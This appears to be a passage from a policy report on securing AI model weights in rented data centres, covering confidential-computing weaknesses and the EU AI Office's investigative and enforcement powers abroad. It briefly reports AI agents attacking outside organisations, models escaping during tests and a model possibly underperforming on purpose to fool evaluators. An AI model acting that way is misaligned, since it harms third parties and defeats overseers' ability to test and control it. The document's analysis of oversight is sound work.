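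Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) notes that threat models for confidential computing have always excluded physical attacks, so the researchers did not show that the chip makers had broken a promise. This exclusion is reasonable for most customers. A hospital that rents a server mainly fears hackers, other tenants and remote administrators. The operator's guards keep strangers away from the machine, and the hospital and the operator want to keep the same people out.

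A model provider that wants to shut out the operator itself still has to rely on the operator's honesty. Intel and AMD assume that somebody trustworthy controls the building. In a rented cluster the operator controls it, and the guards and the technicians who open the servers answer to the operator. Chuang and colleagues write that users of these technologies "must ensure they trust their cloud".

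Even specialists can overlook this. Schambach and colleagues designed EnclaveX to withstand an attacker who can probe a server's memory, but it can't be more resistant to tampering than the processor it runs on. They tested its speed on Xeon 6 processors, which Intel names among the platforms that TEE.fail concerns.

### Who checks, and who vouches for the chip

A model provider can easily end up with an attestation check that is not independent of the operator. In one of Sakurai's experiments, the protected program ran on a machine in Microsoft's Azure cloud, and Microsoft's own attestation service checked it. This was harmless in a speed test, but a model provider that protected its weights this way would be relying on the operator to report on itself.

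A model provider could use a chip maker's service instead. Intel's Trust Authority checks the Intel processor and forwards the GPU's evidence to Nvidia, which makes the GPU, writes most of its firmware and runs the service that checks the evidence. The model provider can compare the measurements on its own computers, but it still needs Nvidia's reference values and revocation list.

Model providers therefore rely on the chip makers instead of the cloud operator. This is probably better for most of them, because an Nvidia engineer has no routine access to a data centre that SpaceX owns, and a chip maker caught signing false attestations would lose customers worldwide. But this concentrates the risk. According to Sakurai, the makers of these processors know either the signing keys or the secrets from which the chips derive them. A spy inside such a company, or a government that could order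 it to cooperate, might be able to make an ordinary machine pass as a protected one. Renting from several cloud operators does not spread this risk if they all use the same chips.

Since the 2025 attacks, several groups have tried to make attestation show who manages a machine as well as what is running on it. In Sakurai's design, an organisation signs a certificate for the unique identifier of each of its processors. The checker compares the identifier in the certificate with the one in the attestation, which takes about five milliseconds. Intel has a similar scheme for its own processors, and AMD can give a cloud company's machines signing keys that identify the company. Chuang and colleagues suggest releasing secrets only to listed processors in secure locations.

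These schemes should stop outsiders who tamper with a server at home and pass it off as one in a guarded data centre, but not a dishonest operator, because the operator signs the certificates for its own machines. Sakurai excludes attackers who can reach those machines and leaves the organisation responsible for guarding them.

A model provider could sign the certificates itself, since Sakurai's design lets any organisation do so. In a rented cluster, the provider would be vouching for machines it had never inspected. At a leased site, it could base the certificates on its own checks by inspecting each server on arrival, recording the processor's identifier and posting its own guards.

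### Losses that confidential computing does not prevent

Some thefts don't require access to the machine's memory. An attacker can send a model a huge number of requests and use the answers to train an imitation or, in some cases, to work out part of the weights. The answers have to leave the protected area for the service to be useful, so only measures such as limiting requests and monitoring customers address this.

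Confidential computing also protects a faulty program as thoroughly as a sound one. Suppose an engineer at the model provider leaves in a debugging feature that sends weights to an outside server. The fingerprint matches because the provider approved that version of the program, so the key service releases the key. The operator might notice an unusual amount of outgoing traffic but could not see its contents, so confidential computing would make the mistake harder to discover.

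Confidential computing does not guarantee that a service stays available. The operator can stop it at any time, and a fire or bomb would also stop it. Gu et al. and Schambach et al. exclude denial of service from their threat models because whoever controls the host can switch the machine off.

Someone who seizes a server gets encrypted drives and memory that has lost its contents, so the weights should be safe at first. But they then have unlimited time to tamper with the hardware. If they extract the processor's signing key, they could impersonate a working server until the model provider removes that processor from its list of trusted processors. The operator therefore needs to report a missing server quickly, even if its drives were encrypted.

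### Which attackers a Security Goal can cite it against

Defenders of confidential computing can argue that it makes theft much harder, even if not impossible. Without it, an administrator could copy the weights from memory remotely. Unless the administrator knows of a flaw like Fabricked, confidential computing means that someone has to reach the server, fit a device and avoid notice. The device is cheap, but getting it into a guarded building is difficult. Sakurai similarly argues that tightly guarded data centres resist these attacks better than other sites.

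The reply is stronger when the operator gives physical access and control of the machine's operating system to different staff, because Chuang and colleagues needed both. If technicians can't change the software and administrators can't enter the server room, a dishonest employee needs an accomplice. This separation does not protect the weights from the operator as a company, which could order both employees to take part.

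Confidential computing is better evidence of protection against some of the attackers in a Security Goal than against others. The judgements in the table are based on the attacks published so far.

| Attacker | Value of confidential computing | What the model provider also needs |
|---|---|---|
| Remote hackers and other tenants | Strong | Current firmware, no EPYC Milan processors, and a key service outside the operator's control |
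| The operator's remote administrators | Fairly strong, but they may control the motherboard's firmware | The same, and a quick way to refuse machines with newly found flaws |
| One technician or guard | Moderate | Separate physical and software access, cameras, and inspections inside the servers |
| A technician and an administrator together, or the operator itself | Weak | Its own guards at the racks, or its own machines |
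| A foreign intelligence service | Weak alone, because it could recruit insiders or target a chip maker | All of the above, and staff screening throughout the supply chain |

The experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted seem to have seen a similar gap. Their top ten priorities include both confidential computing and, in eighth place, a tamper-proof hardware module for model weights. Developing such a module would be much less necessary if today's chips already withstood tampering.

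A signatory would therefore overstate its protection if it told the AI Office that a cloud operator "cannot see" its weights. It could defend the narrower claim that remote staff cannot read the weights on the processors and firmware versions its key service accepts. It should then say who checks the attestations and whether anyone at the operator has access to both the hardware and the host's software. It should also list a newly published attack on those processors among the conditions that would undo its case for acceptable risk, especially if the manufacturer declines to fix the flaw.

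## What the AI Office can reach in a foreign data centre

The AI Office can question Anthropic about a data centre in Tennessee, demand access to the model that runs there, and fine Anthropic or stop it from selling the model in the EU. It cannot enter the building or hold the building's owner responsible for the security of Anthropic's model. The data centre's location outside the EU is only part of the reason, because the rules for general-purpose models don't give the AI Office power to enter a data centre in Frankfurt either.

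### Making rules, investigating and enforcing abroad

A state can make a rule that covers conduct in another country, collect evidence about that conduct, or use force there to carry out a decision. International law restricts the use of force abroad much more than the making of rules. In the *Lotus* case of 1927, the Permanent Court of International Justice held that states have wide freedom to apply their laws to events abroad, but may not exercise their power on another state's territory without permission.

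Article 2 of the AI Act, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), applies the Act to companies that place models on the EU market, wherever those companies are established. The security duty in Article 55 probably covers models on foreign machines too. But an EU official who searched a server room in Tennessee without American consent would be going beyond making rules and exercising power on American territory.

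Investigation is harder to classify, because a regulator can collect a lot of evidence without leaving its office. In 2024 the European Commission inspected the Polish and Dutch offices of Nuctech, a Chinese maker of security scanners, and demanded emails stored on servers in China. Nuctech argued that Chinese law forbade it to hand them over. The President of the EU's General Court refused to suspend the demand, partly because companies could otherwise avoid investigation by keeping their data outside the EU.

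That was an interim ruling about a law on foreign subsidies, but the reasoning would also apply to a model provider that keeps its records in California. It applies less well to a rented data centre, because Nuctech's group controlled the emails, whereas a tenant may have no right to the owner's door records.

### Who has to answer the AI Office

Under Article 88, only the Commission can enforce the rules for general-purpose models, and it entrusts the work to the AI Office. National authorities can ask the Commission to act but cannot open their own cases under these rules. A country with many data centres, such as Ireland, therefore cannot use the rules to send in its own inspectors.

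| Provision | Can the AI Office use it against a model provider? | Against a cloud operator? | Does it include entering premises? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information requests (Article 91) | Yes, directly or through the EU representative | No | No |
| Model evaluations (Article 92) | Yes | No | No |
| Required measures and market restriction (Article 93) | Yes | No | No |
| Fines (Article 101) | Yes | No | No |
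| EU representative (Article 54) | Yes, if the provider is based outside the EU | No | No |

Some cloud operators are also model providers. The AI Office can therefore ask SpaceX how it protects Grok 5 at Colossus II, and the answers about physical security would also apply to Anthropic's weights there. This helps only when the operator happens to be a model provider. CoreWeave and other operators that only rent out machines have no such duty to answer.

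If someone copied Claude's weights at a CoreWeave data centre in the United States, *Article 91* would let the European Commission ask Anthropic for the documents it had to draw up under Article 55 and any other information needed to assess its compliance. That is broad enough to cover the hosting contract, audit reports, the register of copies and the log of key releases. The request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and warn of the fines for false or incomplete answers.

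Anthropic can only hand over what it has, so it would have to ask CoreWeave for camera footage or the names of the technicians on duty. Article 91 does not require CoreWeave to provide them. If CoreWeave gave Anthropic a false account and Anthropic passed it on, the Commission could fine Anthropic only if Anthropic had acted intentionally or negligently. Repeating an operator's account without checking it at all might well be negligent.

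If a provider cannot answer a question, that can still count against it. For example, a provider that cannot find out who entered the room where its weights were stored will struggle to show that it protected them adequately.

### What "access to the infrastructure" means

*Article 92*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, lets the AI Office evaluate a model itself, either to investigate systemic risks or to judge compliance when the answers to its questions are insufficient. It must first consult the Board, which represents the member states. The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the testing and may request access through programming interfaces or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code".

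These words do not specify whether "means and tools" include the machines. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out how evaluations work, clarifies in Article 2(2) that access may include source code, model weights and "access to the infrastructure used for hosting the general-purpose AI model". Summaries of the draft had already listed hosting infrastructure among the things the Commission could ask for. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, the regulation entered into force on 10 August 2026.

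The implementing regulation does not define this access, which could mean a login or a visit, though a login is more likely. An evaluator would do everything else in the list at a keyboard, such as inspecting or changing the system's state while the model runs. Article 92 of the AI Act refers to technical means, and an implementing regulation cannot widen the law it implements. The regulation also has none of the rules that normally come with a right of entry, such as those on sealing rooms or questioning staff.

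EU lawmakers did write such provisions in 2026, for a different purpose. The AI Omnibus added Article 75a (reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 75a AI Act Supervisory and enforcement powers of the AI Office*), which lets AI Office officials enter premises, copy records, question staff and seal rooms during an inspection, with police help if someone obstructs them. But these powers apply to AI systems, meaning finished products such as a chatbot. According to the European Commission's text of *Article 75*, they mainly cover systems whose developer also made the underlying model, and those built into very large online platforms and search engines. ChatGPT and the Claude app appear to be covered.

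Even this power lets officials enter only property "located in the Union". The property must also belong to "the operator concerned". In the AI Act, "operator" means a company such as the provider or deployer of an AI system, not one that runs a data centre. An AWS building in Dublin is therefore not obviously open to officials investigating Anthropic. They would have a better argument for entering a locked room that Anthropic leases there, since the older product-safety rule behind Article 75a refers to premises that a company "uses".

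Officials who entered such a room to investigate a chatbot might notice that the model's weights were badly protected. Article 75a limits the use of the information they collect to "the purpose of this Regulation", and the security duty is part of that regulation, so the AI Office could arguably use the evidence in a case about the model. It could not, however, invent a chatbot investigation to gain entry.

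### Could a tenant grant the access?

The implementing regulation addresses the request to the model provider and does not mention the owner of the machines. The access the provider can grant depends on how it rents them.

In a rented cluster, a model provider can give evaluators accounts on its virtual machines and show them its firewall settings, encryption keys and logs. It cannot let them inspect the virtualisation layer underneath, because it has no access to that layer. A provider that rents whole physical machines can show more, but the cloud operator still controls the building and usually the management controllers.

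Anthropic can grant the AI Office almost no access on Bedrock, because its own staff cannot reach the serving machines. It could instead offer the Office a copy of the same model on machines Anthropic controls. Because the weights are the same, the Office could use that copy to test whether the model can help someone build a weapon, but not whether an AWS employee could steal the copy on Bedrock.

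At a leased site, Anthropic could probably give evaluators access to the servers and, if its lease allows visitors, might be able to invite them into the building. Officials would be there only by invitation, so they could not insist on staying if the landlord objected.

Under the regulation, access may include, but is not limited to, "all levels of access granted to employees ...". This standard is very broad for a provider that owns its machines, but it can be narrow for one that rents them, because its employees may have little access. The Commission can ask for more, but the provider would have to obtain it from the cloud operator.

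Providers must also ensure that access is free of "technical or other constraints that materially impede an appropriate evaluation". A hosting contract that bans outsiders from the machines is arguably such a constraint. Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently fails to make access available. It would be hard to call a provider negligent for signing such a contract in 2024, before these details existed, but much easier if it signed in late 2026.

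Strong security can obstruct an evaluation. If an evaluator altered software protected by confidential computing, the software would fail attestation and could not get the key to the weights. An evaluator who wants to "inspect and modify the system state" would therefore probably need a separate installation. The AI Office could examine the model thoroughly there, but it would still have to judge the security of the real installation from attestations and documents.

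The word "hosting" is also ambiguous. It clearly covers a machine that serves customers, but a provider could argue that a training cluster builds a model rather than hosting it. The better reading includes any cluster that stores a copy of the model under evaluation, because storing a file is an ordinary meaning of hosting. Under a narrower reading, evaluators would miss the machines with the newest checkpoints.

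### Two views of the access rules

CCIA Europe, a trade association whose members include Amazon and Google, opposed much of this in April 2026. Its *Consultation on detailed arrangements on GPAI model evaluations and proceedings* (2026) calls the access listed in the draft "clearly disproportionate". The association wanted programming interfaces to be the normal route, with deeper access only as a last resort, and warned that giving officials the same access as employees would set a dangerous precedent.

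The Future of Life Institute supported the list. *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (Uuk, 2026) argues that testing a model only through its normal interface can miss serious risks. It cites an evaluation of OpenAI's o3 by METR, an independent testing organisation. METR warned that its set-up might not detect a model that deliberately performed badly, and that it had little of the information needed to interpret the results.

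This is a good argument for access to weights and internal reasoning, but a weaker one for access to the data centre, because a model's hidden abilities are the same wherever it runs. Article 55 provides a stronger reason for that access, since it requires providers to protect the infrastructure and an evaluator cannot check that protection through a chat window. Neither submission says much about the fact that the infrastructure often belongs to someone other than the provider.

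Uuk and CCIA Europe disagreed most directly about logs. The Commission may require a provider to disable any logging that could record the Commission's access to the model. Uuk welcomed this because a provider that watched the tests could adapt the model's behaviour to them. CCIA Europe objected that logs are part of the security that Article 55(1)(d) requires, and suggested confidentiality promises and controlled test environments instead.

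CCIA Europe has the better argument on a live production cluster, where a thief could hide in the unrecorded period. The final text partly answers the objection by allowing the order only as far as necessary to protect the evaluation. Renting may offer a solution, because the tenant can switch off its own logs while the cloud operator keeps recording activity on the layers beneath, provided the operator does not share those records with the tenant during the test. The regulation gives the Commission no power to make the operator keep recording or withhold the records.

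The Commission also lengthened the minimum time for replying to its preliminary findings from 14 to 21 days, although CCIA Europe had asked for four weeks. It let providers raise concerns about an expert's independence, and required experts to declare their interests, as Uuk had recommended.

### Ordering changes or taking a model off the market

If an investigation finds weak security, the Commission can request measures under *Article 93*. The wording fits the security duty poorly, because its first point covers measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which deal with documentation, copyright and the EU representative, but not Article 55, which contains the security duty.

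To request better protection for a data centre, the Commission would probably use the second point, on measures to reduce risk. That requires an Article 92 evaluation that has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. Poor protection of a dangerous model could raise such a concern, but the AI Office would have to evaluate the data centre's security without being able to enter it. The third point, on restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model, does not require an evaluation. As the text is written, the Commission can therefore take a model off the market in fewer steps than it needs to request better security, though EU law would still require a proportionate response.

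A negotiated solution is more likely. If a provider of a systemic-risk model offers commitments during a structured dialogue, the Commission can make them binding. Anthropic might promise, for example, to remove its weights from a particular site within three months. The removal would affect the cloud operator even though the Commission had not addressed an order to it.

Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said on 11 September that in extreme cases the Commission can "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). This threat is serious for a company with many European customers, but a withdrawn model stays on the servers in Tennessee, where someone can still steal it and use it against Europeans. If the provider leaves the EU market, the AI Office also loses most of its influence over how the provider protects the weights.

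Article 5(3) of the implementing regulation also lets the Commission order urgent interim measures before it opens formal proceedings, provided there is an apparent infringement and a risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests. CCIA Europe argued that the AI Act allows such orders only for AI systems, so an implementing regulation could not add them for models. Uuk supported the power and wanted it to remain available after proceedings open, but the final text still refers only to measures ordered before then.

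CCIA Europe's legal objection is serious, because the two articles on which the regulation is based provide only for detailed arrangements and procedural safeguards. The Commission could reply that Article 93 already allows it to restrict a model and that an interim order is a temporary form of that power. An EU court may have to decide, and a provider facing such an order because of a theft at a rented site would have a strong reason to bring the case.

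### Fines and the representative in the EU

*Article 101* of the AI Act allows fines when a provider intentionally or negligently infringes the Act, fails to answer an information request properly, ignores a requested measure, or refuses access for an evaluation. The maximum is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the percentage sets the maximum once turnover passes €500 million. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase a fine.

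Such a fine is large, but it can be small compared with the cost of computing power. A company would need annual turnover of almost $42 billion for its maximum fine to equal the $1.25 billion that Anthropic pays SpaceX each month. If moving to a safer data centre meant months without enough chips, a company that considered only money might prefer to risk the fine.

Daily penalties would put more pressure on a company that refused to cooperate. Uuk pointed out that Article 101 and the draft regulation both mention periodic penalty payments without specifying when the Commission may impose them or how large they can be. The final regulation also leaves both points unspecified.

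The EU can collect Commission fines through courts in EU countries, but American courts traditionally refuse to enforce another country's penalties. OpenAI and Anthropic would probably pay anyway, because they have European subsidiaries and customers to protect. A foreign provider with no offices or money in the EU could refuse to pay and give up the EU market.

Under Article 54, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 54 Authorised Representatives of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*, a provider based outside the EU must appoint a representative in the EU before it places a model on the market. The AI Office can contact the representative as well as the provider, or instead of it. The representative must supply documents on request and keep the technical documentation for ten years.

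The representative also has to verify that the provider has met its Article 55 duties, including security. It will normally have to rely on documents, since Article 54 gives it no right to visit a data centre. If it has reason to believe that the provider is breaking the rules, it must end its mandate and immediately tell the AI Office why. A representative that asked to see the hosting arrangements and got no answer might therefore be the first to warn the AI Office. Article 54 does not require a cloud operator to appoint a representative.

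### What the AI Office has asked so far

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that they were titled "Simple request for information" and that providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about Article 55.

Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that the EU wanted to be sure developers had good cybersecurity and physical protection of the infrastructure for their models. The main concern was how they prevent people, or an AI, from stealing a model. The EU's requests to developers also covered outside evaluators' access and how developers monitor the use of released models.

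The Commission thus asked about physical infrastructure in its first requests, so it is risky for a tenant to leave the subject to its landlord. Virkkunen did not name the companies or mention rented data centres. According to Euractiv, the Commission can send a second request if a company does not answer the first, and a company that ignores the second risks a fine.

According to dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026), the Commission had by October demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic about AI agents that had attacked outside organisations. The attacks were the Hugging Face break-in and the three incidents during tests of Claude. The original report, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape during testing. Lawyers disagree on this, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human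 direction’* (2026).

Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) cites Euronews' explanation that the AI Office acted because the documents the two companies had volunteered were insufficient. It also quotes Virkkunen saying the requests concerned "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used".

Neither case involved a theft from a rented data centre, but the Anthropic incidents raise the same difficulty with evidence. They began in a test environment that another company had misconfigured. The AI Office can require Anthropic to explain what happened there, but the model rules give it no matching power over that company.

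*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 6 December that the Commission was still assessing the companies' answers and could open formal investigations that month.

The AI Office also has few people for this work. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counts 36 staff in the unit that evaluates models. Even with a right of entry, a unit this small could visit only a few of the data centres that the leading providers use, and inspecting a data centre takes different skills from testing a model. Independent experts could help with the inspections.

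Mätzler mentions an easier source of evidence, a whistleblower tool that the AI Office has launched. A technician in Tennessee could use it to report an unlocked server room without an EU official having to travel there. But the EU could do little to protect that technician from retaliation by an American employer.

### Laws that supervise cloud operators directly

The EU already regulates the security of cloud companies under laws that do not deal with AI models. The NIS2 Directive sets cybersecurity duties for companies in important sectors, including cloud services and data centres. DORA, the financial-sector law, provides for oversight of technology suppliers on which many banks and insurers depend. The table compares the inspection powers under these two laws with those under the AI Act.

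| Law | Whom it supervises | Inspections in the EU | Inspections outside the EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, model rules | Model providers | No power of entry | No power of entry |
| AI Act, Article 75a | Providers of certain AI systems, and some deployers | Yes | No |
| NIS2 | Cloud and data centre companies that offer services in the EU | Yes | No special procedure |
| DORA oversight | Suppliers designated as critical to finance | Yes | Yes, if the supplier consents and the host country does not object |

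#### NIS2

Unlike the AI Act, NIS2 regulates cloud operators directly. A large cloud company must manage the risks to its systems, including risks from its suppliers. National authorities can inspect the company, order security audits and impose fines. Each country must set the maximum fine at no less than €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A cloud company that offers services in the EU but has no establishment there must appoint a representative.

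But NIS2 may not cover the relevant data centre. If SpaceX rents machines in Tennessee to Anthropic, an American company, and offers no cloud service in Europe, NIS2 probably does not apply to the arrangement. AWS clearly offers services in Europe, but it is less certain that a European authority could supervise an American data centre that belongs to a different company in the same group.

NIS2 also has a different purpose, which is mainly to keep essential services running and limit the damage from attacks. A cloud company must send a national authority or response team an early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. Its duty to tell customers covers incidents that are likely to harm the service they receive. Someone can copy a model's weights without interrupting the service, so the model provider might not be told.

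#### DORA's inspections abroad

DORA is the most useful comparison because it provides for foreign data centres. The EU's three financial supervisory authorities designate critical suppliers, and one of the three becomes each supplier's Lead Overseer. The first list, from November 2025, has 19 suppliers. It includes AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle, but not CoreWeave or SpaceX.

The Lead Overseer can request information, investigate, inspect and make recommendations. If a supplier does not cooperate with its investigations, the Overseer can impose a daily penalty of up to 1% of the supplier's average daily worldwide turnover for up to six months, which adds up to at most about half a percent of a year's turnover. A critical supplier from outside the EU must also set up an EU subsidiary within 12 months of designation for financial firms to keep using it.

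Article 36 allows the Lead Overseer to inspect premises outside the EU when it cannot achieve its aims through the supplier's subsidiary or premises in the EU. The inspection must be necessary and directly related to services for EU financial firms. The supplier must consent, and the Lead Overseer must notify the authorities of the country concerned, who must raise no objection. The supervisory authorities can make cooperation agreements with foreign authorities to prepare for such inspections.

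Even the EU's strongest law on cloud suppliers therefore does not let officials inspect an American data centre without permission. If permission is refused, the Lead Overseer works from the facts and documents it has and records what it could not check. As a last resort, national authorities can require banks to suspend or stop using a supplier that leaves serious risks unaddressed.

This oversight could improve security at a data centre that also holds model weights, since better guards protect every customer. However, it gives the AI Office no right to join an inspection. Because the inspectors would be there for the banks, it also would not justify a visit to a cluster that only trains models.

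### When foreign law forbids an answer

Even a willing model provider may be unable to give the AI Office everything it asks for. China's Data Security Law forbids companies to give data stored in China to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies without official approval. Swiss criminal law prohibits official acts for a foreign state on Swiss territory without permission, so even an informal inspection of a data centre there could lead to a criminal case.

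The EU protects itself in a similar way. Article 48 of the GDPR restricts the recognition of foreign orders to hand over personal data unless they rest on an international agreement. The EU should therefore expect other countries to object to its own demands.

Export controls could affect access to the model itself. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration published a rule requiring a licence to export the weights of the most powerful closed models. The Trump administration announced in May that it would rescind the rule. If the United States brought back a similar rule, OpenAI might need permission before it could send weights to evaluators in Brussels. OpenAI could reduce the problem by letting the evaluators test the model on machines in the United States, but showing controlled technology to a foreign national can also count as an export.

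Measure 7.7 of the Code makes a limited allowance for such conflicts by letting signatories redact their Model Reports when national security laws that apply to them require it. Ordinary trade secrets and confidentiality clauses do not qualify. Export controls are a borderline case, because governments adopt them partly for national security and partly for foreign policy.

The exception is also awkward to apply to rented sites. Suppose an American cloud operator keeps government computers in the same building as a model provider's cluster, and secrecy rules stop the operator from describing the building's defences. The rules bind the operator, and the provider has nothing to redact because it doesn't know what the defences are. Similarly, an American operator that receives a secret surveillance order may be forbidden to tell its customers.

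A redaction under the Code does not suspend Article 55, and Article 91 contains no exception for foreign law. The provider could try to show that the site is secure in another way, such as through a report from a security-cleared auditor that gives conclusions without the secret details. If it can't, the AI Office has to decide how much to accept on trust. The Office could reasonably accept less if the provider chose the site knowing that nobody could describe its defences.

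A better argument for keeping some details from the Commission is that a file listing every copy of a model's weights, with the locks and guards around each one, would be extremely useful to a spy. CCIA Europe complained that the draft set no firm cybersecurity standard for the Commission. The final regulation requires the Commission to assess outside experts' security before appointing them, and the AI Act requires authorities to protect the information they collect. It would be safer for officials to read the most sensitive details at the provider's office than to keep copies.

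### Should cloud operators have duties of their own?

One view is that the EU already has enough leverage. A model provider that wants to sell in Europe must protect its weights wherever they are, and it can use its contracts to require cloud operators to help. The AI Office then deals with a handful of model providers and avoids disputes about its authority over American data centres. This approach also covers SpaceX and CoreWeave as fully as AWS, because it depends on where the model is sold, not where the cloud operator does business.

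This works well when the provider knows what is happening and can move elsewhere, but badly when chips are scarce, the operator hides a break-in, or a small provider has no bargaining power. The Commission's strongest sanctions also come late, and a fine or a withdrawal after a theft does not recover the weights.

The other view is that the companies that own the machines should have duties too. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Lennart Heim and colleagues propose four roles for compute providers. The providers would secure the systems they host, keep records about their largest AI customers, verify some of what those customers do, and help to enforce the rules by restricting customers that break them.

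The first role would help most with Article 55. A cloud operator with its own duty to protect hosted weights could not leave guards, firmware and staff checks for each customer to negotiate. If it also had to report thefts to the AI Office, the Office would not have to rely on a chain of contracts to learn of them. The last two roles are more awkward for a model provider, because a cloud operator that verifies its customer's work may need to see more of it. That access could weaken security when the operator is also a competitor.

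A new duty on cloud operators would still leave the EU with limited power over data centres abroad, however. The EU could easily impose one on AWS, Google and Microsoft, which do a great deal of business in Europe. It would have a weaker claim over an operator whose only link to the EU is that a customer's model is on sale there. DORA regulates suppliers directly but still requires their consent for inspections abroad, and an AI law would face the same limit. The United States could regulate data centres on its own territory without this difficulty.

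The EU's recent cloud and cybersecurity initiatives have mostly had other aims. The Commission's proposed revision of the Cybersecurity Act, published in January 2026, concentrates on certification and on risky foreign suppliers in critical supply chains. The Cloud and AI Development Act, announced in 2025, was meant to at least triple the EU's data centre capacity within five to seven years and to strengthen European cloud services. More capacity in Europe would give model providers more sites that European authorities can reach, but under the present model rules the AI Office could not enter those sites either.

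This weakens the case for relying on market leverage alone, but a general duty on every cloud operator would be clumsy. Following DORA's example, the EU could adopt a narrower rule that allows providers of systemic-risk models to keep unpublished weights only with operators that have agreed to answer the AI Office's questions, report thefts directly and admit inspectors when the host country does not object. The rule would still bind the model provider, so it would apply whether the data centre was in Tennessee or Frankfurt. It would also give small providers the bargaining power with operators that DORA gives banks.

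Its main drawback would be a smaller choice of data centres at a time when chips are scarce. Some operators might refuse, and a model provider could decide to delay a European launch instead of moving to another data centre. The EU would also have to add a power to enter data centres on its own territory, since it could hardly demand access to one in Tennessee without having the same access in Frankfurt.
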